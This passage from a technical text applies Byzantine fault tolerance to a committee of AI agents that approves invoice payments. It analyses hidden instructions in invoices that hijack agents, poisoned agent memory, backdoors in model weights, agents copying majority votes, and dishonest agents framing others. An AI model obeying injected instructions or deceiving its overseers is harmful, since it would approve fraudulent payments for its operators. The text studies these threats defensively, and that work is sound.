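When nodes change keys, they also discard any votes that aren't part of a complete certificate. Otherwise, a node could collect votes for one certificate over several weeks and might gather more than f from nodes that were faulty when they voted, even if no more than f were ever faulty at once.

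With recovery, PBFT can survive any number of faults over its lifetime, as long as fewer than a third of the nodes become faulty within one *window of vulnerability*. According to Castro and Liskov, the window is twice the longest interval between key changes plus the longest time between a node's failure and its recovery. If the committee changes keys every minute and every hijacked agent recovers within eight minutes, the window is ten minutes. In their tests with four nodes, windows of two to ten minutes slowed the service only slightly.

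Ordinary PBFT doesn't rely on timing for safety, but this guarantee does, because it assumes a limit on the number of faults per window. An attacker that slows down the network can delay recoveries and so lengthen the window. The nodes can measure how long a recovery takes and alert an administrator if it takes too long.

### Restarts take nodes away

A node that is rebooting can't vote. If k nodes restart at once while f faulty ones stay silent, a quorum can have at most n − f − k members. Two quorums of that size share at least n − 2f − 2k nodes, which has to be more than f so that they share a correct one. This gives the rule of Sousa and colleagues:

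n ≥ 3f + 2k + 1

A committee that restarts one agent at a time needs twelve agents to tolerate three hijacked ones, and with ten agents it can tolerate only two.

Castro and Liskov keep n at 3f + 1 and stagger the restarts so that no more than f nodes recover at once. Ten nodes would restart in four batches of three, three, three and one. While three reboot, all seven others must answer, so one hijacked agent can pause the committee by staying silent. Payments then wait until the restarting agents are back, but the ledgers still match.

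### When the same flaw remains

Restarting a node removes the attacker but not the weakness that let it in. Castro and Liskov expect restarts to help against bugs that occur at random, bugs that build up while a program runs, such as memory leaks, and attacks that take longer than the window. But a line of hidden text in an invoice may hijack an agent within seconds. If the restarted agent runs on the same model and rereads the invoice, it will probably obey the hidden text again.

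Suppose a system has ten agents that each restart every hour, and an attacker needs 20 minutes to hijack one and can work on only one at a time. The attacker then controls about three agents at once, however long it keeps trying. If each hijacking takes five minutes, it can control all ten. If one invoice can hijack every agent that reads it, restarting the agents more often doesn't limit how many the attacker controls, because they can all be hijacked at once.

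Castro and Liskov suggest changing the software at each restart, for example by rearranging the program automatically so that an attack on the old version fails on the new one. An attacker can defeat such changes fairly easily given enough time, but has only until the next restart. An agent could similarly restart on a different model or with a different prompt, though changing the model gives less protection if both models share the weakness being attacked.

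### Messages that corrupt their readers

Nearly all the protocols in the earlier sections assume, usually without stating it, that receiving a message can't make a correct node faulty. A lie may mislead a flight computer about the time, but the computer keeps running its own program. Ostrovsky and Yung did ask why messages don't spread the virus, since their nodes have to exchange them constantly to defeat it. They answered that the messages have a very special form and "are guaranteed to be virus-free".

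An agent that reads free text from other agents has no such guarantee, because the text may contain instructions. In Buhrman's model, faults also travel with messages, but the attacker moves from sender to receiver and the number of faulty nodes never exceeds f. A hijacked agent stays hijacked after it passes on an instruction. If it persuades two others, one fault becomes three, and those three can persuade more.

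Chu's survey describes an attack called MINJA, which used only ordinary queries to plant false entries in an agent's memory. The planting succeeded 98.2% of the time. The survey also cites other research that found planted entries can change what an agent does on later, different tasks. These attacks target single agents, but they matter for a group because a hijacked agent can also send queries to the others.

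The committee can come close to Ostrovsky and Yung's condition by restricting what its agents send one another. If the only message that reaches another agent's program is a signed "approve" or "refuse" with a request number, and code counts the votes, agents can't send one another instructions. They can still file explanations for human reviewers, as long as they don't read one another's. This blocks only the path between agents. An instruction in the invoice could still reach all ten, since they all read it.

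### Agents that follow the majority

A message can do harm without containing an instruction. An agent may change its vote simply because most of the others disagree with it. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* found that small models can persuade one another of false claims. In the test by Lee and colleagues, honest agents that had solved every problem alone did worse after a discussion with liars, even though the liars were a minority.

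A made-up example shows how much conformity can increase errors. Ten agents each recognise a forged invoice 80% of the time when judging alone. If they vote independently, seven or more approve it in about 0.09% of cases. Suppose instead that they vote one after another, each seeing the earlier votes, and that an agent copies the majority as soon as one side leads by two. If the first two agents both approve, the other eight do the same. The forgery then gets at least seven approvals in about 5.8% of cases, more than sixty times as often, although no agent is Byzantine and none has become worse at reading invoices.

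Agents that copy a wrong vote while following the protocol count towards e, the limit on shared mistakes defined by He and Yu. A designer who measured e on agents voting alone would underestimate it for agents that can see one another's votes. A simple remedy is to have the code around each agent sign the model's vote before showing the model any other votes. If the agents discuss a case afterwards, the company can keep the votes from before and after the discussion and check which agents changed sides.

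### Spread against reset

When messages do corrupt agents, the share of corrupted agents depends on a race between spreading and resetting. The following is an illustration with invented rates. Let β be the number of agents that one corrupted agent would corrupt per day if all the others were clean, and let γ be the average number of times per day that the company resets each agent. If x is the corrupted share of a large population whose members contact one another at random, then

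rate of change of x = βx(1 − x) − γx

The term βx(1 − x) counts new corruptions, which need a corrupted sender and a clean receiver, and γx counts resets of corrupted agents. The two terms balance at x = 1 − γ/β. If γ is at least as large as β, the corruption dies out. The long-run corrupted share stays below a third only if γ exceeds two thirds of β. The table uses β = 3.

| Resets per agent per day (γ) | Long-run corrupted share |
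|---|---|
| 1 | 67% |
| 2 | 33.3%, which is already too many |
| 2.5 | 17% |
| 3 or more | 0% |

Ostrovsky and Yung similarly assume that infection spreads no faster than machines recover, and they call the alternative "a hopeless case". They also cite a study of computer viruses in which the number of infected machines first grew exponentially and then levelled off at some fraction of the network, as it does in this formula.

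An average of 17% corrupted isn't safe in a committee of ten, because the number of corrupted agents fluctuates. With γ = 2.5, and a new infection arriving whenever the last one dies out, more than three agents are corrupted about a quarter of the time. With six resets a day, twice the rate of spread, more than three are still corrupted about 2% of the time.

The formula also assumes that corrupted agents reach others one at a time. In most agreement protocols, every node sends a message to every other node in each round. If those messages could carry an instruction, one corrupted agent might reach all nine others before any reset. No practical value of γ would prevent this, so the designer would have to lower β by restricting the messages.

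Spreading also weakens the case for staggered restarts. Resetting three agents at a time keeps the committee running, but a corrupted agent that hasn't been reset yet can corrupt those that have. Stopping all ten, cleaning them and restarting them together leaves no corrupted agent to spread the fault. The committee has to pause, but a protocol built for partial synchrony can tolerate that.

### What a reset has to clear

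Restarting an agent's program clears the model's context, the text it is currently working from. This repairs the agent only if the harmful text is stored nowhere else. Chu describes an agent that finds a document in a routine web search. The document corrupts the agent's long-term memory and affects its behaviour weeks later in an unrelated session. An agent that reloads this memory after a restart is corrupted again within moments.

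Repairing memory is harder for agents than for PBFT's nodes. Correct replicas hold identical data, so a node can find a corrupt section by comparing digests. Ten agents that have worked on different tasks have different notes, so comparing them doesn't show which notes are bad. The company can restore each agent's memory from an earlier copy if it knows when the corruption began. It can also have the agents start each payment with no memory, and a committee that checks one invoice at a time may lose little by this.

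Shared files need cleaning at the same time as the agents. If agent 3 has left an instruction in a folder that all ten read, agents that are reset one by one will read it again. Tools can cause the same problem. Chu mentions servers that look like legitimate tool providers but hide instructions in their tool descriptions, and a clean agent that reconnects to one reads those instructions again. Queued outgoing messages also need deleting. Otherwise the restarted agent sends what the attacker prepared, as in Sasaki's model, and the committee needs n > 6f instead of n > 4f.

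Some harmful behaviour comes from a model's weights rather than from stored text. Chu's survey includes backdoors, which are hidden responses trained into the weights. Some of these backdoors survive later safety training. Reloading the same weights restores the backdoor, so removing it would require a different model.

But an agent's record of its own signed votes has to survive the reset. Otherwise the agent could sign "approve" for an invoice it had already refused, and so equivocate without an attacker. The signing program should keep this record outside the memory that the reset clears.

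## Trusted hardware and lower replica counts

A hijacked agent could erase the record of the votes it has signed and then sign different ones. Designers can prevent this by keeping the record in a trusted component, which keeps working correctly even if an attacker controls the rest of the node. If every node has one, a group under partial synchrony needs only 2f + 1 nodes instead of 3f + 1. The payments committee could then tolerate three hijacked agents with seven members, the same number it would need if agents could only crash.

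### A counter that signs

Veronese, Correia and colleagues, in *Efficient Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, reduced the trusted component to a counter and a key. Before a node sends a message in their protocol MinBFT, a relative of PBFT, its component adds one to the counter and returns a certificate that ties the new number to that exact message. The component never repeats or skips a number. A hijacked node can still stay silent or lie, but it can't get two different messages certified under the same number.

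The smallest MinBFT group has three nodes, one of which may be faulty, and a quorum is two nodes. Two quorums may share only one node, and that node may be faulty. PBFT prevents this by making quorums large enough that any two share at least one correct node.

Suppose node 0 is the leader and has been hijacked. It wants node 1 to book invoice 4471 as payment 8, and node 2 to book invoice 4472 as payment 8. Without components this would work, because each of the two would count the leader's proposal and its own vote as a quorum. With components, the run goes differently:

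1. Node 0 has "pay 4471" certified and gets number 8. It sends this to node 1 only.
2. Node 1 books invoice 4471 as payment 8. It also sends everyone its own vote, which includes the leader's certificate.
3. Node 0 has "pay 4472" certified for node 2, but the component returns number 9. Node 2 has only processed messages up to number 7, so it doesn't act on number 9 yet.
4. Node 2 finds number 8 inside node 1's message and books invoice 4471 as payment 8, just as node 1 did.

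If node 1's message is late, node 2 waits, because nodes must process each sender's messages in order. Without this rule, node 2 could have acted on number 9 alone, and the two ledgers would have differed even though the leader never used a number twice.

A change of leader poses a similar problem. The new leader hears from just two nodes, and the only one of them that voted for invoice 4471 may be faulty and hide its vote. MinBFT therefore requires each node's request for a new leader to include every message the node has had certified since the last checkpoint. The request is numbered in the same sequence as those messages. If the checkpoint was message 20 and the request is message 31, the node must include messages 21 to 30. If it leaves out message 26, which was its vote, correct nodes reject the request.

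MinBFT also saves a round of voting compared with PBFT. In tests configured to tolerate one fault, its peak throughput was about 10% higher than PBFT's when the counter ran in a separate virtual machine. A Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip found in many PCs, protected the counter better but was far slower. It took 797 milliseconds to issue a certificate and allowed only one increment every 3.5 seconds. These delays would make a file server nearly unusable, but a committee whose models take 45 seconds to answer could tolerate them.

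### Logs and counters

*Vivisecting the Dissection* (Bessani, Correia and colleagues, 2023) traces the reduction to 2f + 1 nodes to a 2004 system whose trusted component was distributed over several machines. *Attested Append-Only Memory* (Chun, Maniatis and colleagues, 2007) replaced this with a separate component for each node, called A2M, which keeps logs made up of numbered slots. A node can add an entry after the last one, but it can't change an entry or go back to a slot it skipped. When another node requests the contents of slot 8, the component signs a statement of the entry, so the node that keeps the log can't show different entries for that slot to different nodes.

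A log takes up memory and needs code to add, look up and delete entries. *TrInc* (Levin, Douceur and colleagues, 2009) replaces the log with a key and a counter that never decreases. The component doesn't store the messages it has certified, so the nodes have to store the certificates. Having less code makes the component easier to verify. Veronese and colleagues could think of nothing simpler than a counter that would still give the nodes a common sequence.

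In MinBFT, a faulty leader can get two conflicting proposals certified under different numbers, and the other nodes detect the conflict by reading the leader's messages in order. Other designs tie each number to a particular decision. In Hybster, a later protocol, the number depends on the current leader's term, the position in the sequence and the phase of the protocol. The trusted component certifies at most one message for each combination, so a node can check a message without having seen the earlier ones. However, the component has to contain some of the protocol's rules.

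### Why signatures are still necessary

A component that prevents equivocation doesn't lower the threshold by itself. Clement, Junqueira and colleagues proved in *On the (Limited) Power of Non-Equivocation* (2012) that an asynchronous group still needs 3f + 1 nodes unless a receiver can prove to others what it received. Their proof concerns reliable broadcast, which is easier than agreement because the correct nodes need not output anything if the sender is faulty.

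Decentralized Thoughts' *Neither Non-equivocation nor Transferability alone is enough for tolerating minority corruptions* (2021) explains the result with three parties, A, B and C, of which A is the sender:

- *Run 1.* All three are correct. A sends "refuse" to the others, but the message to C is delayed. B tells C that A said "refuse", and C has to accept this, because A might have crashed after B had already output "refuse".
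- *Run 2.* B is faulty. A sends "approve", and the message to C is delayed again. B tells C that A said "refuse". C has the same information as in run 1, so it outputs "refuse", while A outputs "approve".

B's component doesn't prevent this, because B has lied about A without sending two versions of any message. If A's messages carried signatures that B could pass on, C could insist on seeing the signed original, and B would have none that supported the lie. Signatures alone aren't enough either, because a faulty sender can still sign two different values.

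Clement and colleagues also proved that the combination is enough. Their general method turns a protocol that tolerates crashes into one that tolerates the same number of Byzantine faults, with no additional nodes or messages, although the messages become much longer. Each message has to be one that the sender's program would have produced from valid earlier messages. In an AI agent, this requirement can be checked for the code that counts votes, but the model's own vote is an input from outside that code, so the method can't be used to check whether the vote was reasonable.

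### A client without an answer

*Dissecting BFT Consensus* (Gupta, Rahnama and colleagues, 2023) argues that protocols with 2f + 1 nodes rely too heavily on trusted components and give up too much to use fewer nodes. One objection is that a client may never receive confirmation that its command has gone through.

In another example with three nodes, node 0 is a faulty leader that sends a command to node 1 but not to node 2. Nodes 0 and 1 form a quorum, so node 1 pays the invoice and reports this to the accounts system. Node 0 doesn't reply, so the accounts system, which needs two matching replies, keeps waiting. Node 2 asks for a new leader, but a change takes two requests, and node 1 hasn't detected a fault, so it doesn't make one. Node 1's vote reaches node 2 too late to help, because node 2 ignores messages from the old leader's term after making its request. The accounts system may have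 to wait for the next checkpoint. With four nodes and quorums of three, at least two correct nodes would have received the command, and both would have replied.

Bessani and colleagues, who include several of MinBFT's designers, accept that this can happen, and point out that PBFT has the same weakness when clients wait for n − f matching replies, as they do with one of its shortcuts for reading data. They propose that each node forward the proof to the others once it has decided. They calculate that with f = 10 and 500 commands in each batch, this adds 2% more messages, and 10% more data if each command is 256 bytes. With f = 30, the additional data rises to 89%. Gupta and colleagues had warned that such forwarding could add a lot of overhead in large groups, and these figures support them for short commands, though the overhead would be very small for a committee of seven.

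### Turning back the counter

Many of these protocols run their counters in an *enclave*, a protected area of a processor that the operating system can't read. An enclave can store its state on disk in encrypted form, but it can't verify that the copy it later reads back is the latest one. An attacker who controls the machine can therefore carry out a *rollback attack* by saving a copy, letting the counter advance, and then restoring the saved copy.

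Gupta and colleagues show that one rollback is enough to break agreement. A faulty leader has a payment certified as number 1 and sends it to node 1. It then resets its counter, has a different payment certified as number 1, and sends that to node 2. Each receiver forms a quorum with the leader, so the two ledgers differ from the first entry. Chips with counters that survive a restart would prevent this, but they are slow and allow only a limited number of writes.

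Bessani and colleagues reply that a component need not store its state on disk. In Hybster, the key and the counter exist only in the enclave's memory. A restart erases both, so the node can't certify anything and counts as crashed. Before a planned restart, an administrator can copy the state and reinstall it afterwards. This design protects safety, but a power cut that hits more than f machines stops the whole service.

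The scheduled restarts that remove an attacker from an agent therefore become harder. The person or program that reinstalls the counter could install an old value, so the company has to trust them as much as the component. Bessani and colleagues say that, as far as they know, nobody has worked out how to handle start-up, recovery and membership changes in systems with trusted components.

### Working on several commands at once

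A counter that only goes up can't certify message 8 after message 9, so nodes have to handle commands in order, whereas PBFT nodes can work on many at once. Gupta and colleagues therefore propose going back to 3f + 1 nodes, with only the leader using a trusted component. In tests with 97 nodes, their protocols processed up to 185% more commands than protocols with 2f + 1 nodes, and up to 100% more than protocols without trusted components.

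Bessani and colleagues answer that a MinBFT leader can send its next proposal before the nodes finish the last one, and that a node can run several counters in parallel. They calculate that a leader in the new design sends about 50% more data than in MinBFT, and that each node does about twice as much signature work. These figures are calculated, whereas Gupta and colleagues measured running systems, so the question of speed remains open.

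Bessani and colleagues also found a gap in the published description of the new protocols. A leader may create new counters, but the description doesn't make clear how the other nodes know which one is current. A faulty leader might therefore certify two payments as number 8 on two different counters, even if the trusted component works correctly.

The dispute over rollback matters much more for the payments committee than the dispute over speed. The committee's models are slow anyway, whereas a single reset counter could make the company pay the wrong invoices.

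### Physical attacks on enclaves

Veronese and colleagues warned that a trusted component is an additional point of failure, and that even their TPM version couldn't withstand a physical attack. In autumn 2025, several academic teams demonstrated such attacks on modern server processors, using inexpensive devices connected between the processor and its memory to defeat the protection of Intel's and AMD's enclaves. Some teams extracted the keys that a processor uses to prove an enclave is genuine. Intel and AMD responded that they had not designed the enclaves to resist attacks requiring physical access to the memory.

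The risk of physical tampering depends on who has the machine. If a company runs all its agents in its own locked server room, an attacker who hijacks an agent through an invoice has no physical access to the hardware. In a group of agents from several companies, each company owns the machine containing the trusted component that is supposed to restrain it, so a dishonest company could open its own server without anyone noticing.

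How far the damage from a compromised trusted component spreads depends on the cryptography. In MinBFT's fastest version, all the components share secret keys so that each can check the others' certificates. An attacker who extracts those keys from one component can forge certificates for every node. In the slower version, each component has its own private key, so an attacker who breaks one component can forge certificates only for that node.

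### What hardware can attest about an agent

In *remote attestation*, a processor signs a digest of the program it has loaded, and someone elsewhere compares it with the digest they expect. For an AI agent, the digest could cover the surrounding code, the standing instructions and the model's weights. The other members could then check that an agent's owner hasn't replaced the model they tested. If the hardware also signs each vote together with a digest of the invoice, they can check that the model produced that vote on that invoice and that no program changed the vote on the way.

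By 2026, several large companies ran models on attested servers, mainly to protect privacy. Apple introduced its Private Cloud Compute in 2024, and Google and Meta announced similar services in 2025. Before sending any personal data, a user's device checks which software the server runs. Nvidia's data-centre processors, the kind of chip that large models run on, can also produce attestations. A committee would need additional software to turn these services' attestations into proof of who voted for what. An agent that calls a model through an ordinary web interface receives only text and has to trust the provider's claim about which model wrote it.

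Attestation identifies a model but doesn't show that its aims or judgement are sound. If training has left a model with a tendency to get payments through, the digest of its weights will still match the expected one on every run. A hidden instruction in an invoice doesn't change the weights or the code, so the hardware will correctly attest that the approved model read the invoice and voted to pay it.

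A counter also can't detect whether two pieces of free text contradict each other. An agent might have "invoice 4471 looks fine" certified as message 12 and "I would hold 4471 back" as message 13. To stop an agent from voting twice, the component itself has to enforce one fixed-format vote per request. Everyone who acts on votes, including the bank, must also ignore votes without a certificate.

### Seven agents or ten

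Trusted counters let the committee tolerate three hijacked agents with seven members and a quorum of four, instead of ten members and a quorum of seven. The smaller committee makes three fewer model calls for each payment. The company also needs fewer different models to keep faults independent, and Bessani and colleagues note that such variety is limited and expensive to maintain.

Suppose a flaw in the hardware lets all seven counters certify two messages with the same number. The flaw does no harm on correct agents, whose programs never request a second certificate. But a hijacked leader can now send one payment to agents 2 to 4 and another to agents 5 to 7, both as number 8. Each payment gets three votes from its group and one from the leader, which makes the four it needs. A single hijacked agent has then split a committee designed to tolerate three. Buying the counters from two makers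 doesn't solve this, because one hijacked agent with a broken counter is still enough.

A committee can allow for some broken counters by using larger quorums. If b is the largest number of hijacked agents whose counters may also fail, any two quorums have to share at least b + 1 agents. Since the committee can wait for only n − f votes, this requires

n ≥ 2f + b + 1

With b = 0, this gives 2f + 1, and with b = f it gives the usual 3f + 1. Ten agents with counters could therefore tolerate four hijacked agents, as long as at most one of the four also had a broken counter. The protocol would need another round of voting, as in PBFT, because a leader with a broken counter can again make conflicting proposals.

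Smaller quorums also leave less room for mistakes. The last column of the table shows how many mistaken agents, together with three hijacked ones, are enough to approve a forged invoice.

| Committee | Votes needed | Silent agents tolerated | Hijacked agents that can split it | Mistaken agents needed to pay a forged invoice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten without counters | 7 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Seven with counters | 4 | 3 | 1, if its counter fails | 1 |
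| Seven with counters | 5 | 2 | 3, if their counters fail | 2 |
| Ten with counters | 7 | 3 | 4, if their counters fail | 4 |

With seven agents and a quorum of four, three hijacked agents can reach the quorum if one honest agent misreads the invoice, even if every counter works perfectly. Raising the quorum to five helps a little, but three silent agents can then block every payment. Since language models make mistakes far more often than counters do, the company has good reason to keep ten agents. It can still give them counters, so that an attacker has to hijack four agents and break their hardware to split the committee.

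## Identifying the participants that broke the protocol

If an attacker hijacks four of the ten agents, no protocol can guarantee that the other six will agree. The company may still be able to prove which agents were responsible, and anyone with the list of public keys can check the proof.

### Two certificates from the same round

PBFT uses quorums of 2f + 1 out of n = 3f + 1 nodes and relies on any two quorums sharing at least f + 1 nodes. If more than f nodes are faulty, this overlap makes it possible to identify culprits. Suppose two certificates from the same round support different decisions. At least f + 1 nodes must have signed both. A correct node signs only one vote per round, so those nodes are all faulty.

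For example, suppose agents 1 to 7 sign a certificate for paying invoice 4471, and agents 4 to 10 sign one for refusing it. Agents 4, 5, 6 and 7 signed both, so they broke the protocol. The other six signed only one each, and the certificates don't prove that any of them broke it.

This proof works however many agents are faulty, because it doesn't rely on anyone's testimony. However, it may not expose everyone involved. If agent 3 helped plan the attack but signed only one of the certificates, the proof won't identify it.

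### Why conflicts across rounds are harder

A correct agent sometimes has to change its vote in a later round, so two conflicting signatures don't always prove guilt. In PBFT, an agent that voted for one payment may support another after a change of leader, if the new leader presents the right evidence. Suppose agents 4 to 7 are faulty and the committee goes through three views, each with its own leader:

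1. In view 1, agents 1 to 7 sign commit votes for invoice 4471. Only agent 1 receives all seven votes, and it books the payment.
2. In view 2, the new leader asks what the agents have supported so far. Agents 8 to 10 missed the earlier votes and truthfully report nothing. Agents 4 to 7 also report nothing, which is a lie. These seven reports allow the leader to propose invoice 4472. Agents 4 to 10 vote for it in the first ballot, but the view ends before anyone decides.
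3. In view 3, the next leader presents those seven votes. Agents 2 and 3 follow the rules and switch to invoice 4472. Agents 2 to 8 sign commit votes for it, and agent 8 books it.

Agents 2 to 7 have now signed commit votes for both invoices, but agents 2 and 3 did nothing wrong. The reports that agents 4 to 7 signed in view 2 contradict their commit votes in view 1, which proves that they broke the protocol. An investigator therefore has to find the first view in which a conflicting proposal won a ballot and compare the reports from that view with the earlier certificate.

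*Polygraph* (Civit, Gilbert and Gramoli, 2021) presents what it calls the first accountable Byzantine consensus algorithm. The algorithm reaches agreement if fewer than a third of the n nodes are faulty. If more are faulty and cause a disagreement, it eventually identifies at least n/3 of them. *Brief Announcement*, a 2020 summary of this work by the same authors, explains that detecting equivocation isn't enough, and that nodes need additional logs covering a number of rounds that grows with n. Communication grows with n⁴, according to the 2019 preprint of *Polygraph*, although a blockchain that used the algorithm on 80 machines processed more than 10,000 transactions per second.

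The committee can avoid searching through old views by adding a final step. Once an agent has decided, it signs a confirmation that names the request and the decision but not the view. Nobody acts on a decision without seven confirmations. A correct agent decides only once per request, so it never signs two different confirmations for the same request. Two conflicting sets of seven confirmations therefore identify at least four agents that broke the protocol, as in the same-round case.

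Later work has made accountability easier to add. *As easy as ABC* (Civit, Gilbert and colleagues, 2021) describes protocols that give correct nodes proof identifying f + 1 faulty nodes whenever the correct nodes disagree. *Scalable Accountable Byzantine Agreement and Beyond* (Civit, Collins and colleagues, 2026) presents a general method for adding such guarantees to existing protocols. Gramoli (2025), who coauthored that paper, says the resources the newer approach needs grow more slowly than n².

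### How much evidence each protocol leaves

Protocols that tolerate the same number of faults can leave very different amounts of evidence. In *BFT Protocol Forensics*, Sheng, Wang and colleagues (2020) analysed what an investigator can prove after correct nodes have decided differently. They let the investigator collect records from other correct nodes, whereas *Polygraph* requires the two disagreeing nodes to identify the culprits themselves. The table applies their results to ten nodes and f = 3. VABA is an asynchronous protocol, and LibraBFT is a version of HotStuff designed for Diem, a cryptocurrency project backed by Facebook.

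| Protocol | Faulty nodes | Honest nodes whose records are needed | Culprits the records can prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| PBFT with every message signed | 4 to 6 | 1 | At least 4 |
| VABA | 4 to 6 | 1 | At least 4 |
| HotStuff, if votes state the view of the certificate they rely on | 4 to 6 | 1 | At least 4 |
| HotStuff, if votes contain only that certificate's digest | 4 to 6 | 4 | At least 4 |
| HotStuff, if votes contain neither | 4 | All 6 | At most 1 |
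| LibraBFT | 4 to 8 | 1 | At least 4 |
| PBFT with authentication codes | 4 | All 6 | None |
| Algorand | 4 | All 6 | None |

The three versions of HotStuff reach agreement equally well and differ only in what a vote contains. If a vote doesn't identify the certificate it relied on, a faulty node can claim that it had a good reason to switch its vote. HotStuff's threshold signatures also don't show who signed, so Sheng and colleagues replace them with combined signatures that include a list of the signers.

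In most of these protocols, evidence identifying the faulty nodes is no longer guaranteed once seven of the ten nodes are faulty. Seven nodes are a quorum, so they can produce a certificate without showing any honest node the messages that would incriminate them. LibraBFT does better because a node can't accept a block without having the earlier blocks, which contain the certificates.

The PBFT version with authentication codes leaves no proof of who broke the protocol, because only a message's receiver can use the code to verify who sent it. Suppose the records contain votes for one invoice from agents 1 to 6 and 10, and votes for another from agents 4 to 10. Agents 4 to 6 may have voted twice and forged a vote from agent 10 with agent 7's help. Or they may have voted once, and agents 1, 2, 3 and 10 forged the other votes in their names. Both explanations involve four faulty agents and fit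 the same records, so any verdict might convict honest agents.

In Algorand, a blockchain protocol that assumes a known limit on message delay, faulty nodes can break agreement by withholding votes from some honest nodes, which then switch to the other value. An investigator can't tell whether the nodes that switched never received the votes or are lying about it.

Smaller committees also leave less evidence. With signatures and a known limit on message delay, seven agents can tolerate three faults, but Sheng and colleagues prove that if four are faulty, no such protocol can guarantee proof of guilt for more than one of them. Suppose agents 1 to 3 are honest and agents 4 to 7 are faulty. Agent 4 works with agents 1 to 3 on one decision while agents 5 to 7 stay silent. Agents 4 to 7 also produce a record of a run in which they reached the opposite decision and agents 1 to 3 were silent. Only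 agent 4 took part in both, so only agent 4 is provably guilty. A company that relies on signatures and timing to use seven agents instead of ten therefore gives up most of its ability to identify attackers.

### Logs that other nodes can replay

*PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007) describes a system that checks everything a node's program sends, in any protocol. Each node keeps a log of its inputs and outputs. Every entry has a digest that also covers the entries before it, and the node signs the latest digest when it sends or acknowledges a message. The node then can't alter an old entry without contradicting a digest it has already signed.

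Each node also has *witnesses*, other nodes that regularly request its log. They feed the recorded inputs into a trusted copy of the node's program and compare the results with the recorded outputs. Any difference proves a fault. A node might try to avoid detection by keeping one log for agent 4 and another for agent 5, each of which looks correct. But agents 4 and 5 send the signed digests they receive to the witnesses, who ask the node for a single log that contains both, and it can't produce one.

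PeerReview *exposes* a node when there is proof that it broke the protocol, and only *suspects* a node that fails to answer. A suspected node can clear itself by responding. Haeberlen and colleagues prove that no correct node is ever exposed or remains suspected forever.

To be certain of catching every observable fault, each node needs enough witnesses that at least one is honest, and the number of messages grows with n². This limits the system to a few hundred nodes. Accepting a small chance of failure greatly reduces the message traffic. If a third of 1,000 nodes are faulty, each node needs 334 witnesses for certainty, but by the paper's formula, 13 are enough to keep the chance that any node has only faulty witnesses to one in a thousand. Checking messages at random reduces the traffic further.

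Replaying a log works only if the program is deterministic, so a witness can't replay a language model and expect the same words. A committee can instead record the model's vote as an input and replay the code that signed and counted it. That would expose an agent whose code changed the vote or counted seven approvals when it had received six, but it wouldn't show whether the vote was right. Haeberlen and colleagues describe the same limit with a weather station that reports a light breeze as a heavy gale. Nobody can detect the error from the station's messages alone, but comparing them with a nearby station's might reveal it.

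### Silence

If an agent signs two conflicting votes, the signed votes are evidence against it. A silent agent leaves no such evidence, and under partial synchrony its messages may just be late, so accusing it after any fixed time risks accusing an honest agent. *Accountable Liveness* (2025) shows that nodes can obtain proof against those that stall a protocol, but only if the network is timely enough and the number of attackers is limited. Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2026) state in *Vigil* that the network has to be timely more than half the time.

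An agent can also be silent towards some agents and behave normally towards the rest. Suppose agent 3 sends nothing to agents 8, 9 and 10. They complain, but agent 3 says it sent everything. Either agent 3 is faulty or the other three are lying about what they received, and either is possible when f = 3. Cheng and colleagues prove that no protocol can identify a single attacker that is silent towards f or fewer honest nodes.

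The Vigil protocol can identify nodes that are silent towards a larger number of others, if message delay has a known limit. Each node publishes a signed list of the votes it received, and the others check disputed claims. A node counts as guilty only if more than half of all nodes accuse it. In a test in which the network lost 2% of messages, 0.002% of honest nodes were wrongly counted as guilty under this rule, compared with 91.2% under a rule that required only f + 1 accusations.

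Silence is even weaker evidence that an agent broke the protocol when the agents are language models, because an honest agent may spend 45 minutes on an invoice. If ordinary code promptly sends "no opinion" when the model is slow, the other agents have more reason to suspect an agent that sends nothing.

### What a signature can prove about an agent

If agent 4 signs both "approve" and "refuse" for one request in the same round, its signatures prove that it broke the protocol. But if it approves a forged invoice in a correctly formatted vote, it has followed the protocol. The certificate shows that agent 4 approved the invoice, which helps the company review the agent's record, but it doesn't show whether the agent was mistaken, hijacked or disloyal.

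Haeberlen and colleagues distinguish between the letter and the spirit of the law. In a shared storage system, a member that contributes nothing can be convicted only if the rules set a minimum contribution. The payments committee can also turn some good practices into rules. If a valid vote must include a signed record of the supplier lookup, an agent that skips the lookup and votes anyway has broken the protocol. Following the rule doesn't prove that the agent drew the right conclusion from what it found.

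Even a valid proof of double voting shows only which key signed the conflicting votes, not why. Someone may have stolen the key, or an operator may have restored an agent from a backup that lacked its latest votes.

### Inferring the culprit from a transcript

When a group of agents fails without breaking a protocol, developers read the transcript to find out what went wrong. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, tested whether a language model could do this instead. They collected 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. For each failure, human experts identified the earliest mistake whose correction would have led to success, and the agent that made it.

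The researchers gave GPT-4o, a 2024 model, the whole transcript at once, showed it one step at a time until it found a mistake, or repeatedly asked it which half of the transcript contained the mistake. The table averages the results across automatically generated and hand-built systems, and across tests with and without giving GPT-4o the correct answer to the original task.

| Method | Named the right agent | Named the right step |
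|---|---|---|
| Whole transcript at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| One step at a time | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Repeated halving | 40.5% | 13.6% |
| Random guess | 20.6% | 11.6% |

No method was best at both tasks. All three methods almost never found the right step in the longest transcripts, which had 93 to 130 steps. The reasoning models OpenAI o1 and DeepSeek R1 did not consistently do better than GPT-4o. The task was also hard for people. Three experts spent about 84 hours on the labels and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their own first judgements.

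These models are old, so the percentages are weak evidence of what the best current models could do. Newer methods have scored higher. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports the best accuracy so far in finding the step on the same benchmark, but its method still finds the step much less often than it finds the responsible agent. *BLADE* (2026) tests methods without giving them the correct answer, which is closer to the position of a company that doesn't yet know whether an invoice was genuine.

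Better models can't remove all the uncertainty, because some failures have several causes. If agent 2 misreads an amount and agent 5 fails to check it, correcting either mistake might have prevented the incorrect payment. Under the rule Zhang and colleagues use, agent 2 is responsible because its mistake came first. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) instead introduces a benchmark that accepts more than one defensible answer.

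A dishonest agent could also write its messages to make another agent look responsible. The failures in the 2025 benchmark came from ordinary mistakes, so they don't show how well the methods would resist such deception. Signatures would stop the agent from forging another's messages, but its own messages could still mislead the model that reads them.

Inference from transcripts could help a developer decide which agent to improve first. In one hand-built system, all three methods correctly identified the agent that caused the most failures overall, despite many errors on individual cases. Such inference would be a poor basis for fines, because even the best method blamed the wrong agent in nearly half of all cases.

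### What a penalty acts on

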